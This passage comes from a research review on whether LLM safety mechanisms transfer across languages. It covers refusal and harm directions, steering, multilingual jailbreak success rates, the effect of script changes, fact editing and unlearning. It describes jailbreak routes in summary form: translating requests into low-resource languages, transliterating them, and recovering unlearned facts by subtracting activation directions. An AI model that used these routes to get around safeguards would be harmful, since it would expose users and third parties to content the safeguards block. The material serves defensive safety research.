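Matched pairs reduce this problem. In *Decided Upstream, Written Late*, Kompella and Mahajan (2026) used 100 harmful requests, each paired with a harmless one in similar wording. They studied Sarvam-30B, a reasoning model for English and Indian languages, in English, Hindi, Bengali, Punjabi, Tamil and Malayalam. For each language, they computed the direction that separates the harmful requests from the harmless ones. At a middle layer, the English direction had an average cosine of 0.90 with the Indian-language directions, which had cosines of about 0.95 with one another. Before scaling, the English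 vector was also about one and a half times as long as the others. So the model seems to represent harm along the same direction in the Indian languages but less strongly, which fits the lower scores that Aziz and colleagues found in low-resource languages.

Kompella and Mahajan then computed a second direction by comparing cases where the model refused with cases where it complied. This direction was almost perpendicular to the harm direction, with an absolute cosine of at most about 0.1 at every layer. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* reports a similar distinction: steering along a harmfulness direction could make models treat harmless instructions as harmful, while steering along a refusal direction tended to make them refuse without changing that judgment.

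Adding the harm direction to Sarvam-30B at every generated token turned 65% of its harmful answers in the Indian languages into refusals, while the model refused only 4% of harmless requests. A random direction of the same size turned about 13% of the harmful answers into refusals. The second direction, computed from the refusals themselves, had no reliable effect in a small test, so a direction can describe refusals well without causing them.

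Languages also seem to differ in what happens between recognising harm and refusing. Sarvam-30B is a mixture-of-experts model, so each token passes through only a few of the 128 specialised networks, or experts, in a layer. Kompella and Mahajan listed the ten experts in each layer whose use was most closely related to harm. The overlap between the English list and the Indian languages' lists, measured as the number of experts on both lists divided by the number on either, was 0.43 at a middle layer and 0.03 at the last one. They suggest this could explain why safety fails in one language but not another. They didn't test the idea by changing which experts the model uses, so the lists could also differ because each language words a refusal differently.

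Sarvam-30B also writes out its reasoning before it answers, mostly in English letters even when the request is in an Indian language. If it judges the request in English, the grammar of the original is even less likely to matter. A second model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, does not write out its reasoning but showed a similar fall in overlap between experts. It answered 28% of harmful requests in the Indian languages and 7% of those in English.

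### Safety features and the language of the output

If later processing depends on the language, changing a safety feature might also change the language of the answer. In *When Safety Speaks a Language* (August 2026), Upadhyaya and Sikdar investigated this in Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B, using sparse autoencoders and eight languages: English, Chinese, German, Arabic, Vietnamese, Indonesian, Russian and Hindi. At each layer, they chose the five features that best predicted a harmful answer, the five that best predicted a harmless one, and the five that best identified the language of the prompt.

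The safety features predicted the models' behaviour best in the late layers, but in Llama and Gemma, languages shared these features most in the middle layers. English shared the least in the late layers of all three models. Its features' directions had a similarity of at most about 0.1 with those of any other language in Llama and Gemma, and 0.25 in Qwen. For comparison, the features for harmless answers in Indonesian and Vietnamese had a similarity of 0.75 in Qwen.

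In one experiment, Upadhyaya and Sikdar removed Vietnamese features for harmless answers and replaced Vietnamese features for harmful answers with Chinese ones. The table shows the effect on the models' Vietnamese answers.

| Model | Similarity of Vietnamese and Chinese features | Change in harmful answers, in points | Fall in share of lines in Vietnamese, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.03 | −6.3 | 0.4 |
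| Gemma-2-9B | 0.22 | −1.9 | 5.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.81 | −4.0 | 61.3 |

High similarity didn't make the intervention more effective. In Qwen, where the features were most alike, much of the output was no longer in Vietnamese. Qwen's safety features also resembled its features for identifying Vietnamese and Chinese, so changing the safety features probably disturbed the language features too. In a Hindi experiment, removing features for harmful answers reduced harm in all three models, but Llama and Qwen, whose safety and language features were similar, often stopped writing in Hindi, while Gemma mostly continued.

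Because there are only a few experiments, some other difference between the models could be responsible. Features that identify a language may also respond to its script, vocabulary or grammar. Even if the similarity causes the switch to another language, grammar may not be involved.

The other August 2026 study, by Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*, found very little sharing between English and four African languages. Native speakers of Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili corrected machine translations of harmful questions and also adapted the questions to local culture. Oppong and colleagues then computed how much of the English direction e reappears in r, the difference between harmful and safe requests in the other language:

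retained share = (r·e) / (e·e) = cos θ × ‖r‖ / ‖e‖

In Llama, the Swahili difference had a cosine of 0.46 with the English direction and was 0.59 times as long, so its retained share was 0.46 × 0.59, or 27%. The share was below 10% in every other reported combination of model and language, and negative in several. The adapted questions gave much the same results as the literal translations, so cultural references were not the main obstacle.

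Their evidence about behaviour is indirect. They computed the probability that a model would produce a standard refusal phrase, such as "I'm sorry" or its equivalent in the target language, and found an average of about 1%. This measure misses refusals that are worded differently, and models that write a language badly may give a low probability to any fixed phrase in it. But poor command of the language can't explain everything, since in one case Mistral complied with a harmful request in coherent, grammatical Swahili.

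### Why the studies disagree

The studies use "refusal" and "harmfulness" for overlapping things. Wang and colleagues derive a "refusal direction" from the difference between harmful and harmless requests, and Aziz and colleagues derive a "harmfulness direction" from the same contrast. The studies also differ in how they measured the geometry and whether they changed the model's activations.

| Study | Groups compared | Measure of geometry | Intervention |
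|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Harmful and harmless requests | Cosine, silhouette score | Added and removed directions |
| Ivanova | Harmful and harmless requests | Cosine, silhouette score | Added and removed directions |
| Aziz and colleagues | Harmful and harmless requests | AUC along one direction | Added and removed directions |
| Kompella and Mahajan | Matched requests; refusals and compliance | Cosine, overlap of experts | Added directions |
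| Upadhyaya and Sikdar | Harmful and harmless answers | Similarity of selected features | Changed features |
| Oppong and colleagues | Harmful and safe requests | Cosine, retained share | None |

Some of the conflicts come from these choices. Wang and colleagues found weak separation outside English, while Aziz and colleagues found that harm was easy to detect, and both can be right. Suppose harmful requests always score 1 along some direction and harmless ones always score 0, but requests of both kinds vary by ten units in topic. The AUC along that direction is 1, but the silhouette score is close to 0 because distances between requests depend almost entirely on topic.

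A similar difference may explain why English appeared isolated in Upadhyaya and Sikdar's study, although Wang and colleagues found that the English refusal direction transfers well in the same three models. Upadhyaya and Sikdar compared five features at a time, chosen by how the model answered, while Wang and colleagues used one direction that combines everything separating the two kinds of request. The similarity of a few features is weaker evidence than Wang and colleagues' direct test of whether the English direction changes refusals in German or Chinese.

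The results of Aziz and colleagues are harder to reconcile with those of Oppong and colleagues. For Amharic in Llama, Oppong and colleagues found a retained share of −7%, so harmful requests scored lower on average than safe ones along the English direction. An AUC well above chance normally requires harmful requests to score higher. The two teams used different requests and layers, and Aziz and colleagues averaged over ten languages instead of using English alone. Any of these differences could explain the disagreement. Computing both measures on the same Amharic requests at several layers would show which one does.

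A low cosine also doesn't prove that an intervention will fail. In Ivanova's experiment, the Bashkir and English directions had a cosine of about −0.01 at the layer she used for the English direction, yet adding the English direction prevented half of the harmful answers in Bashkir. The Bashkir direction may be a poor estimate of what the model uses to refuse in Bashkir, or the two directions may match elsewhere in the model, since they were more similar in later layers. Oppong and colleagues focused on a single layer and didn't steer the models, so an English direction might still increase refusals in Hausa or Twi. Aziz and colleagues steered models in Swahili and Amharic using a direction from high-resource languages, and this increased refusals, though unevenly across models.

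Even behavioural tests can give conflicting results, because a model can refuse in words while doing what the user asked. In *PRISM*, Bonás, Almeida and colleagues (2026) measured whether models propose harmful actions with software tools, such as filtering job applicants by neighbourhood. They computed a direction from requests in five languages and applied it in Arabic, which they had not used to find or tune the direction. In Llama-3.1-8B, this reduced the rate of harmful actions by 22 percentage points. They checked only in English whether the model could still use its tools properly for harmless tasks, so the intervention might have made it less useful in Arabic.

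## Multilingual jailbreaks: grammar or training data?

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets past a model's safeguards. In 2023, translating harmful requests into low-resource languages such as Zulu got past GPT-4's safeguards 79% of the time, compared with less than 15% for high-resource languages. *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues, 2026), a review of 50 studies, cites this result as early evidence of the problem.

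Translating a harmful request into another language now mostly fails to jailbreak commercial models. Marx and Dunaiski (2026), in *Multilingual Jailbreaking of LLMs Using Low-Resource Languages*, found that only DeepSeek's model gave harmful answers to more than 10% of translated requests. In a 2023 test in Swahili, GPT-3.5 had done so for 83%. *Helpful to a Fault* (2026) tested GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Flash and Qwen3-Next as agents and found that they weren't consistently more likely to help with harmful tasks in languages other than English.

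The safety of smaller models still varies widely between languages. In *Do Methods to Jailbreak and Defend LLMs Generalize Across Languages?*, Atil, Passonneau and Morstatter (2025) sent the same 200 harmful requests to six models in ten languages. GPT-4o gave unsafe answers to 3–8% of the requests, depending on the language. For Llama-3.1-8B, the figure ranged from 6% in English to 54% in Bengali.

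A model can also fail to refuse because it misunderstands the request. *TukaBench* (Akinode, Li and colleagues, 2026) therefore counts off-target replies separately from harmful ones. The table compares English with the average of six African languages: Amharic, Chichewa, Hausa, Igbo, Swahili and Yoruba.

| Model | English: harmful | English: off-target | African languages: harmful | African languages: off-target |
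|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 39.9% | 3.8% | 38.1% | 44.1% |
| GPT-5.2 | 5.8% | 3.5% | 9.3% | 7.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 10.9% | 8.4% | 7.5% | 12.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 13.9% | 5.0% | 32.6% | 24.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.1% | 21.9% | 2.4% | 44.0% |
| Average of 16 models | 15.8% | 6.1% | 17.2% | 20.1% |

On average, models refused less often in the African languages (63%) than in English (78%), but mainly because they gave more off-target answers. GPT-4.1 classified the answers, and its labels matched those of native speakers 80% of the time in Swahili but only 57% in Amharic, which makes these figures less certain.

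### Six explanations

Researchers have several explanations for the remaining differences between languages, and each makes a different prediction:

| Explanation | Prediction |
|---|---|
| Too little training text | The model also does badly at ordinary tasks in the language and often misunderstands requests |
| Too little safety training | The model understands the language but answers harmful requests, and more safety training fixes this |
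| Script | The rate changes when the same sentence appears in a different script |
| Word splitting | Languages whose words the model splits into more tokens have higher rates, even within one script |
| Translation errors | Correcting the translations changes the rate |
| Grammar | Languages with similar grammar have similar rates, in every model and with any amount of training text |

These causes often occur together. A language with little training text may also have an unusual script and poor machine translation, so a correlation with any one of them is weak evidence that it is the cause. Rahbar's agreement probes had a similar problem, since most of those that failed were in the languages most unlike the rest.

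According to Lemofouet and colleagues, most studies attribute multilingual jailbreaks to differences in the amount of training text in each language. They add, without citing a study, that models split words in languages with rich word structure into many tokens, which makes refusals less reliable. If so, grammar would matter indirectly, through the number of tokens.

### The same languages in four models

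*Multilingual Safety Alignment via Self-Distillation* (Qin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested four models on 315 harmful requests in ten languages. Native speakers had checked the translations, so translation errors are unlikely to explain large differences between languages. The table gives each untreated model's failure rate in seven of the languages. Failures include both unsafe answers and invalid ones, such as nonsense.

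| Language | Word structure | Qwen-3-8B | Qwen-2.5-7B | Llama-3-8B | Llama-2-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thai | Isolating | 9.5% | 6.7% | 10.8% | 51.4% |
| Vietnamese | Isolating | 10.5% | 7.6% | 13.7% | 12.7% |
| Arabic | Fusional | 12.7% | 9.5% | 11.4% | 36.8% |
| Korean | Agglutinative | 13.3% | 8.6% | 17.5% | 15.9% |
| English | Mixed | 13.7% | 7.3% | 2.5% | 1.0% |
| Javanese | Agglutinative | 19.7% | 15.6% | 39.4% | 9.5% |
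| Swahili | Agglutinative | 94.9% | 99.0% | 69.5% | 32.1% |

The failure rates don't match differences in word structure. Korean and Swahili both string endings or prefixes together, yet Qwen-3-8B fails seven times as often in Swahili as in Korean. The rates don't match differences in tense marking either. Korean and Swahili verbs mark the past, unlike Thai and Vietnamese verbs, but Korean's rate is nearly the same as the rates for Thai and Vietnamese.

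If grammar caused the failures, a language should also rank similarly in every model, because its grammar stays the same. But Thai has the highest failure rate of the ten languages in Llama-2, while in the other three models it has the second lowest or ties for it. When the languages are ranked by failure rate, the order in Qwen-3-8B has a rank correlation of 0.88 with the order in Qwen-2.5-7B, 0.72 with Llama-3-8B and 0.01 with Llama-2. The agreement among the three newer models isn't evidence that grammar is the cause, since their training text probably favours many of the same languages.

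Llama-2's trouble with Thai fits a lack of training text much better than a grammatical cause. When Qin and colleagues gave the models school maths problems in Thai, Llama-2 solved 1.6% of them, while the other three solved 60–77%. Script may have contributed, because Llama-2 did far better in Vietnamese, which also lacks tense but uses Latin letters. Ability doesn't fully explain the failures, because Llama-2 solved none of the maths problems in Swahili but had a much lower failure rate there than the newer models.

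### What the Swahili figure measures

The 94.9% for Qwen-3-8B doesn't mean that it gave dangerous help in 94.9% of cases. In one example from Qin and colleagues, the model mistook a harmful Swahili request for a question about wedding money, then repeated the same few words over and over, yet they label its reasoning unsafe.

The results depend heavily on how researchers count such answers. For Qwen2.5-7B in Swahili, Qin and colleagues found a failure rate of 99%. Atil and colleagues, who counted only unsafe answers, found 36% on the AdvBench requests and 17% on another set. *Minionese* (Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra, 2026) found 96% on 385 AdvBench requests. It counted every answer that wasn't a refusal, after removing those that failed basic checks of language and length. A long string of repeated Swahili words could pass those checks.

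Too little safety training, rather than poor Swahili, was probably the main cause of Llama-3-8B's unsafe answers to Swahili requests. Qin and colleagues trained models to answer a non-English request as they would if they could also see the request in English and reason about it in English. The training requests were in English, Chinese, Arabic and Bengali, yet Llama-3-8B's failure rate in Swahili fell from 69.5% to 4.1%. The model must already have known enough Swahili to recognise most of the harmful requests. If Swahili grammar made refusal harder, brief training in other languages was enough to overcome the difficulty.

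Qwen-3-8B improved less. With the more successful of two versions of the method, its failure rate was still 63.8%, though only 6.7% of its answers were unsafe and 57.1% were invalid. In one case it identified the harm while reasoning in English, then wrote nonsense in Swahili. Qwen-3-8B therefore seems to have a second problem, poor command of Swahili, which safety training can't fix.

### Resources and script in *Minionese*

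Ifebi and colleagues tested Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Aya-Expanse-8B in 18 languages, sorted into four tiers by amount of training text. After plain translation, Llama failed to refuse about 8% of harmful requests in the top tier and more than 70% in the bottom two. The worst rates included 97% in Zulu, 98% in Scottish Gaelic and 100% in Yoruba. All three languages have very little training text, but their grammars differ greatly: Zulu builds long words from many pieces, Scottish Gaelic changes the forms of its words, and Yoruba words rarely change form.

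Swahili seems to be an exception. Ifebi and colleagues put it in the third tier with Turkish, Indonesian and Hindi, but its rate was much higher than theirs, at 96% in Qwen and 95% in Aya. Swahili was probably put in the wrong tier. Marx and Dunaiski give its share of Common Crawl as 0.0095%, less than a tenth of the usual threshold for a low-resource language. Aya's developers trained it for 23 languages, including Turkish, Indonesian and Hindi but not Swahili.

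Ifebi and colleagues tested the effect of script by rewriting the translated requests in different letters, which kept the words and grammar the same. For Korean in Latin letters, Llama failed to refuse 99% of the requests and Aya 98%. Chinese and Hindi gave similar results in Llama. Any answer other than a refusal counted as a successful attack, so the rates may be high simply because the models failed to understand the unusual spelling.

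The results for languages that already use Latin letters are harder to explain. Converting Yoruba to Latin letters should change little apart from its accents and dots, yet Qwen's rate fell from 75% with ordinary Yoruba spelling to 0% after conversion. A change in script can't easily account for this drop, although Ifebi and colleagues conclude that script determines how well the attack works. *IndicJR* (2026) similarly compares requests in native, Latin and mixed scripts for South Asian languages.

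Amharic provides weaker evidence about script and word splitting. Akinode and colleagues found that models gave far more off-target replies in Amharic than in Hausa, which they consider about equally well resourced. On requests written for African settings, GPT-5.2 gave a harmful or off-target reply 43% of the time in Amharic and 18% in Hausa. They suspect the cause is the Ethiopic script, which models split into many tokens. But Amharic and Hausa also differ in grammar and vocabulary, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the script.

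Evidence about translation quality is also mixed. In Marx and Dunaiski's longer conversations, native speakers who corrected the machine translations got harmful answers more often than an automated system did, by 12 points in isiXhosa and 13 in isiZulu. Marx and Dunaiski attribute this to better translation, but human testers also raised the rate by 15 points in English, which needed no translation.

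### One shared refusal component

Ifebi and colleagues also paired every harmful request with a harmless one of similar wording and tried to tell them apart with probes on the models' activations. The probes had an AUC of at least 0.85 in the top three tiers, but fell close to chance in the late layers for Yoruba and Zulu. Aziz and colleagues found that harm was easier to detect in low-resource languages, perhaps because their harmful and harmless requests were less closely matched.

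A model may use several directions for refusal, so Ifebi and colleagues computed five, all perpendicular to one another. They chose directions that separated harmful from harmless requests in English and, as far as possible, in other languages. Only the first separated the two well outside English. In Qwen, harmful requests scored 9.7 higher than harmless ones on this direction in English and 5.3 higher on average in other languages. On the second direction, harmful requests outside English scored 0.9 lower than harmless ones, so adding it might make the model less safe in those languages.

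This helps explain how Wang and colleagues could transfer a single refusal direction so widely, even if other parts of the refusal mechanism differ between languages. However, even the first direction barely separated the two kinds of request in Swahili and the bottom-tier languages. Ifebi and colleagues measured activations along these directions but did not steer with them, so the directions' effect on refusals is unknown.

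They think the other four directions reflect differences between scripts. In Aya, though, the second direction failed in both Japanese and Korean, which have different scripts but similar grammar. Both languages put the verb at the end of the sentence and use polite verb endings. This is one of the few results here that grammar could explain. But the models differed, and in Qwen one of the directions singled out Arabic instead.

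### Comparing languages with similar grammar

A better test would compare two languages with nearly the same grammar but different amounts of training text. Akinode and colleagues don't analyse their data this way, but it includes such a pair, Swahili and Chichewa. Both are Bantu languages written in Latin letters, and they sort nouns into many classes and build verbs in much the same way. Swahili is the best resourced of the African languages in the study, while Chichewa is in the lowest-resourced group.

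On 100 directly translated requests, all nine models in the detailed results gave harmful answers more often in Chichewa than in Swahili. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave harmful answers to 47% of the requests in Chichewa and 11% in Swahili, and Llama 4 Maverick to 29% and 9%. The smallest gaps, such as 2% and 0% in GPT-5.2, could be due to chance. All the models received the same translations, so a difference in translation quality could affect all nine. But if grammar were the main cause, the two languages should have had similar rates, because their grammars are similar.

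Tajik and Persian would allow researchers to separate script from training text as well. Ivanova, whose model answered 92% of harmful requests in Tajik, describes the two as largely mutually intelligible. But Tajik uses Cyrillic letters and has far less text available. Researchers could test both languages in both scripts:

| | Persian script | Cyrillic |
|---|---|---|
| Persian | Ordinary Persian | Persian with unfamiliar spelling |
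| Tajik | Tajik with Persian spelling | Ordinary Tajik |

If the model refused most requests in ordinary Persian, grammar could hardly explain the 92% rate in Tajik. If it stopped refusing the same Persian requests when they were written in Cyrillic, spelling would be a likely cause. Writing the Tajik requests in Persian script would show whether the model can apply what it learned from Persian. If the rate stayed near 92%, Tajik vocabulary or poor translation might be responsible.

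The experiment looks feasible. *TajPersLexon* (2026), a dictionary resource for the two languages, cites several systems that convert between the scripts, as well as a collection of texts in both. Native speakers would still need to check the conversions, because Persian script usually omits short vowels and software has to guess them when converting to Cyrillic. Ivanova didn't test Persian, and nobody seems to have published the full comparison.

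### Two artificial languages

Tajik and Persian could help rule grammar out, but they couldn't show what grammar does, since they share most of it. For that, researchers need two languages that differ in one grammatical rule and nothing else. They could make them as follows:

1. Create a large body of text in an artificial language A, in which every verb about the past must end in *-ka*. Include optional words for "yesterday" and "last year".
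2. Delete every *-ka* to make language B. The vocabulary, word order, script and optional time words stay the same.
3. Train one small model on English and A, and another on English and B. Repeat this with several random starting points.
4. Give all the models the same safety training, in English only.
5. Test an English past-tense direction and an English refusal direction in A and B, and compare how often the models refuse harmful requests in each language.

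If the argument from grammar is right, the tense direction should work less well in B, while refusals and the refusal direction should work equally well in both. If refusals were also weaker in B, grammar would matter more for safety than the existing evidence suggests. Texts in B are slightly shorter because they lack *-ka*, so the researchers would have to decide whether "equal data" means the same number of sentences or the same number of tokens.

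Taguchi and Sproat (2025), in *Creating ConLangs to Probe the Metalinguistic Grammatical Knowledge of LLMs*, built a system for making such languages. Users choose features such as word order, tense and how to mark it, and a language model rewrites English sentences to fit. In their tests, models handled common grammatical patterns better than rare ones. If researchers used this system to write A and B separately, the language with the rarer grammar might contain more mistakes, and the effect of those mistakes could look like an effect of grammar. Automatically deleting *-ka* avoids this problem.

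Taguchi and Sproat tested whether models could apply grammatical rules, not whether they refused harmful requests in the new languages. According to Lemofouet and colleagues, Upadhayay and Behzadan further trained safety-trained models on new or artificial languages, which weakened the models' safeguards even when the new text was harmless. Anyone who taught A and B to an existing chat model would therefore need a third model trained on the same amount of extra English, to separate the effect of grammar from that of further training. Neither study compares two languages that differ only in whether speakers must mark one concept.

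## Concept edits across languages

A concept edit changes the model's weights, so it affects everyone who uses the model afterwards, whereas steering ends when the researcher stops adding the direction. Researchers use concept edits to correct a fact, remove information about a person or a dangerous subject, or weaken a social association such as the one between nurses and women. If an edit made in English doesn't reach other languages, anyone can recover the deleted information by asking in another language.

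*Edit Once, Update Everywhere* (2025) sets two conditions for a successful edit across languages. The model must give the new answer to the translated question, and its answers to unrelated questions must stay the same.

### Changing a fact

Suppose a researcher wants a model to complete "The main economic form in medieval Europe was" with "industrial manufacturing" instead of "manorial economy". The most common methods treat a feed-forward network as a memory and rewrite one entry:

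1. Run the model on the sentence and record the vector k that enters the network's last matrix, W, at the words "medieval Europe".
2. Search for an output vector v that would make the model answer "industrial manufacturing".
3. Change W so that it turns k into v and disturbs other outputs as little as possible.

In its simplest form, the new matrix is

W′ = W + (v − Wk)kᵀ / ‖k‖²

Suppose the Chinese version of the sentence produces a vector with the same length as k and a cosine similarity of 0.3 to it. The edit then changes the output for the Chinese sentence by only 30% as much as for the original. So the effect of a fact edit in another language, like that of a steering direction, depends on how much the two languages' vectors overlap.

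The sentence about medieval Europe comes from *CLM-Bench* (2026), for which Hu, Zhou and Xiao prepared 1,010 false facts in Chinese and English. They inserted 1,000 of them at once with MEMIT, a method of this kind. The table shows how much of the new answers two of their four models reproduced.

| Model | Language of the edit | Tested in Chinese | Tested in English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | Chinese | 63% | 20% |
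| Llama-3-8B | English | 44% | 75% |
| Qwen2-7B | Chinese | 68% | 22% |
| Qwen2-7B | English | 47% | 81% |

The 44% probably does not reflect transfer from English to Chinese. When Hu and colleagues made the English edits to Llama-3-8B with another method, the edits failed even in English (20%), but the Chinese score was 43%. The measure counts matching tokens, so a model can apparently score about 43% in Chinese and 20% in English without having learned the new facts. The true transfer may therefore be close to zero in both directions.

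A shortage of Chinese text can't easily explain this, because Qwen2-7B was trained on a lot of Chinese and had similar results. Making each edit in both languages worked much better, with scores of 63% in Chinese and 73% in English for Llama-3-8B.

The Chinese and English changes to the weights were almost perpendicular, with cosines of 0.03 to 0.04. Hu and colleagues conclude that the model stores knowledge separately for each language, but the formula for the edits suggests a weaker conclusion. For a single fact, the cosine between two edits is the cosine between their input vectors multiplied by the cosine between their output changes. If both were 0.2, the product would be 0.04, even though the two languages' input vectors would be partly aligned, as would their output changes.

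### Unlearning people and subjects

Most experiments on unlearning use TOFU, a set of questions and answers about 200 invented authors. A model can't have met these authors in its original training, so researchers control what it knows about them:

1. Train the model on all the authors.
2. Choose a few authors for it to forget, often two.
3. Train it again to make the correct answers about those authors less likely, while preserving its answers about the others.

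The simplest version of step 3 minimises

loss = −α₁ × (error on facts to forget) + α₂ × (error on facts to keep)

The minus sign rewards the model for getting the first group wrong. Other versions train it to give "I don't know" a higher probability than the correct answer.

Xiang, Ohrimenko and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs*, used this second version and varied the language at each step. The table shows results for Qwen2.5-7B when they taught and tested the facts in one language but unlearned them in another. Each score is the share of answers that a separate model judged to match the correct answer in meaning.

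| Taught and tested in | Score before | Unlearned in English | In German | In Turkish | In Russian | In Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 93 | −90 | −17 | −16 | −13 | −7 |
| German | 90 | −41 | −86 | −8 | −10 | −3 |
| Turkish | 99 | −55 | −29 | −95 | −16 | −17 |
| Russian | 95 | −10 | −11 | −3 | −90 | −6 |
| Chinese | 82 | 0 | +2 | +6 | +2 | −77 |

Unlearning nearly always succeeded when researchers used the language in which the facts were taught, and mostly failed when they used another language. Unlearning in English had a large effect on facts taught in German and Turkish, but none on facts taught in Chinese.

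The model can sometimes retrieve a fact that it can't express in the language of the question. After learning the facts in English, it scored 11 on German questions, but 61 points higher when Xiang and colleagues told it to answer in English. The model that learned the facts in Turkish also scored only 11 on English questions, and the difference between retrieving a fact and expressing it helps explain how unlearning in English could still damage Turkish answers.

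A low score doesn't always mean that a model has forgotten, because a test that compares an answer with the expected words can't detect the same information given in another language. Hwang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering the Potential Risks in Unlearning*, taught two models personal details about invented people in five languages, then had the models unlearn some of them in English. Llama 2 still gave the exact answer 36% of the time in English and 57–64% of the time in the other languages. Qwen2-7B's score fell to zero in every language except Chinese, but the model had begun to answer almost every question in Chinese, sometimes with the information it was supposed to have lost.

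The choice of layer also matters. *Layer-Targeted Multilingual Knowledge Erasure in Large Language Models* (Li, Chandrasekaran and Yu, 2026) tried to make Llama-3.1-8B unlearn school chemistry, a stand-in for dangerous knowledge, using English, Spanish and Portuguese text. The method pushes the activations for chemistry questions towards random vectors. At layer 30, near the output, this had almost no effect in any language. At layer 2, accuracy in chemistry fell to 2% or less in all seven languages tested, but accuracy in history and law also fell, from 58% to 1% in German and from 62% to 0% in Italian. The questions are multiple choice, so a model that had only forgotten chemistry would still get about a quarter of them right by chance. Scores near zero suggest that the model had stopped answering properly.

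Li and colleagues report much better results from changing a middle layer, where languages share the most. They found that the knowledge had disappeared from the model's intermediate layers as well as its answers. But unlearning that isn't limited to such a layer may only hide the facts. Xiang and colleagues found that unlearning mainly affected the late layers and left the similarity between languages in the early and middle layers almost unchanged. They then computed the average change in activations that unlearning caused, using English questions about different authors, and subtracted it while the model ran. This restored over half of the lost English performance in Qwen and about 90% in Gemma-2-9B. It also restored some of the facts in the other languages, especially Chinese.

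The strength of this intervention was chosen using the forgotten facts, so the figures show the most an attacker could expect. Still, a direction found in English can partly undo an edit meant to last, including in languages with very different grammar.

### Do edits to facts depend on grammar?

A reader could object that grammar should have nothing to do with these failures. English and Chinese both express a topic such as the economy of medieval Europe in ordinary words, and no language marks it with a verb ending. The argument from grammar therefore gives no reason to expect special difficulty with facts.

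The results mostly support this objection. German grammar is much closer to English than Turkish grammar is, yet unlearning in English lowered scores on facts taught in Turkish by 55 points and on facts taught in German by 41. The three languages do share the Latin alphabet, so an author's name can look the same in all three, whereas a Russian or Chinese text may spell it in other characters.

Lizzo and Heck (2026), in *Evaluating Cross-Lingual Unlearning in Multilingual Language Models*, tested the effect of script more directly by writing Hindi and Chinese in Latin letters. Unlearning in English carried over better to Hindi in Latin letters than to Hindi in its usual script, and the pattern was similar for Chinese. The grammar was identical in both versions, so it can't explain the difference. They also found more transfer in Llama 4 than in Llama 3, which suggests that better multilingual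 training helps. Most unlearning methods still failed outside the training language, and the main exception was their own method, which removes a set of directions from the weights.

*Multilingual Amnesia* (Farashah, Khandelwal et al., 2026) provides the best evidence for an effect of grammar. The study trained Aya-Expanse-8B on the TOFU facts about fictional authors in ten languages, then unlearned the facts about two authors in one language at a time. Unlearning mostly affected only the language it was done in. After unlearning in English, for example, the model gave a made-up prize for one author when asked in English, but correctly named the Prix Goncourt when asked in French. Transfer between languages correlated with similarity in syntax at 0.35 to 0.40, depending on the method, but with similarity in sounds at only 0.12 to 0.17.

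Syntactic distance therefore accounts for 12–16% of the variation. The p-values are also calculated as if the 90 language pairs were independent, a problem Rahbar's permutation test was designed to avoid. Languages with similar syntax often share vocabulary or ancestry too. The correlation justifies further investigation, but it doesn't show that grammar controls how facts are stored.

Grammar can still affect the answer's form. If an edit makes a Finnish model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, the model has to write *Eiffel-torni on Roomassa* ("The Eiffel Tower is in Rome"), where the ending *-ssa* means "in". A test that accepts only the dictionary form *Rooma* would wrongly count this as a failure.

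### Gender stereotypes and the gender that grammar needs

Edits to stereotypes may transfer across languages better than edits to individual facts. Farashah and colleagues also trained Aya to answer "Unknown" to questions such as which nationality a wealthy person has. Doing this in English substantially reduced stereotyped answers in all ten languages. However, the model may partly have learned a general preference for "Unknown", since the researchers had to add a penalty to stop it from giving neutral answers to unrelated questions.

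Gender is harder to edit because a model needs some of the information. It shouldn't assume that a salesperson is a man, but it should know that a king is. Limisiewicz, Mareček and Musil (2025), in *Dual Debiasing*, try to remove the stereotype and keep the fact:

1. Give the model sentences such as "The salesperson laughed because", using 219 occupations, and record the vectors that enter its feed-forward networks.
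2. Find the output vectors that would make a gendered word, such as "he" or "she", most likely.
3. Do the same with words that really specify gender, such as "king" and "queen".
4. Change the weights to remove the dimensions related to the stereotypes, except those that mostly carry factual gender.

For step 4, they start from a method that looks for a matrix P that changes the activations X as little as possible while removing their correlation with the stereotype Z:

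minimise the average of ‖PX − X‖², subject to Cov(PX, Z) = 0

In English, the edit halved the influence of stereotypes on Llama 2 13B's choice of pronoun. The influence of factual gender fell by 36%, compared with 51% without any attempt to protect it. The two kinds of gender information evidently overlap, so the edit can't separate them completely.

Limisiewicz and colleagues then edited ALMA-R, a translation model based on Llama 2, and tested its translations from English. A German translation of "The mechanic called the customer because she had finished the repair", for example, needs the feminine *die Mechanikerin*. The stereotype gap in the table is how much better the model does when a person's gender fits the stereotype for the job. The male–female gap is how much better it does for men than for women.

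| Language of the editing prompts | German: stereotype gap | German: male–female gap | Czech: stereotype gap | Czech: male–female gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 30.5 | 3.7 | 26.3 | 2.1 |
| English | 28.5 | 11.1 | 21.2 | 7.9 |
| German | 14.4 | 3.3 | 15.1 | 21.6 |
| Czech | 24.3 | 6.2 | 17.2 | 14.6 |

The English edit barely reduced the stereotype gap in German, while the German edit halved it to 14.4. Elsewhere the paper gives 22.6 for what seems to be the same test, which would still be a larger improvement than the English edit's. In Russian, which none of the edits used, the gap fell from 10.2 to 7.0 with the English edit and to about 4 with the German or Czech one.

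The amount of training text explains this poorly, because English dominated Llama 2's training but gave the weakest edit. The results fit the argument from grammar better, since German, Czech and Russian all mark gender on nouns and the words that agree with them, whereas the English prompts require only a pronoun. But the task also differs. The model continues a sentence in the English prompts and translates in the German and Czech ones, and the test also measures translation. A fairer English edit could use translations from Finnish, where the model has to choose between "he" and "she" for *hän*.

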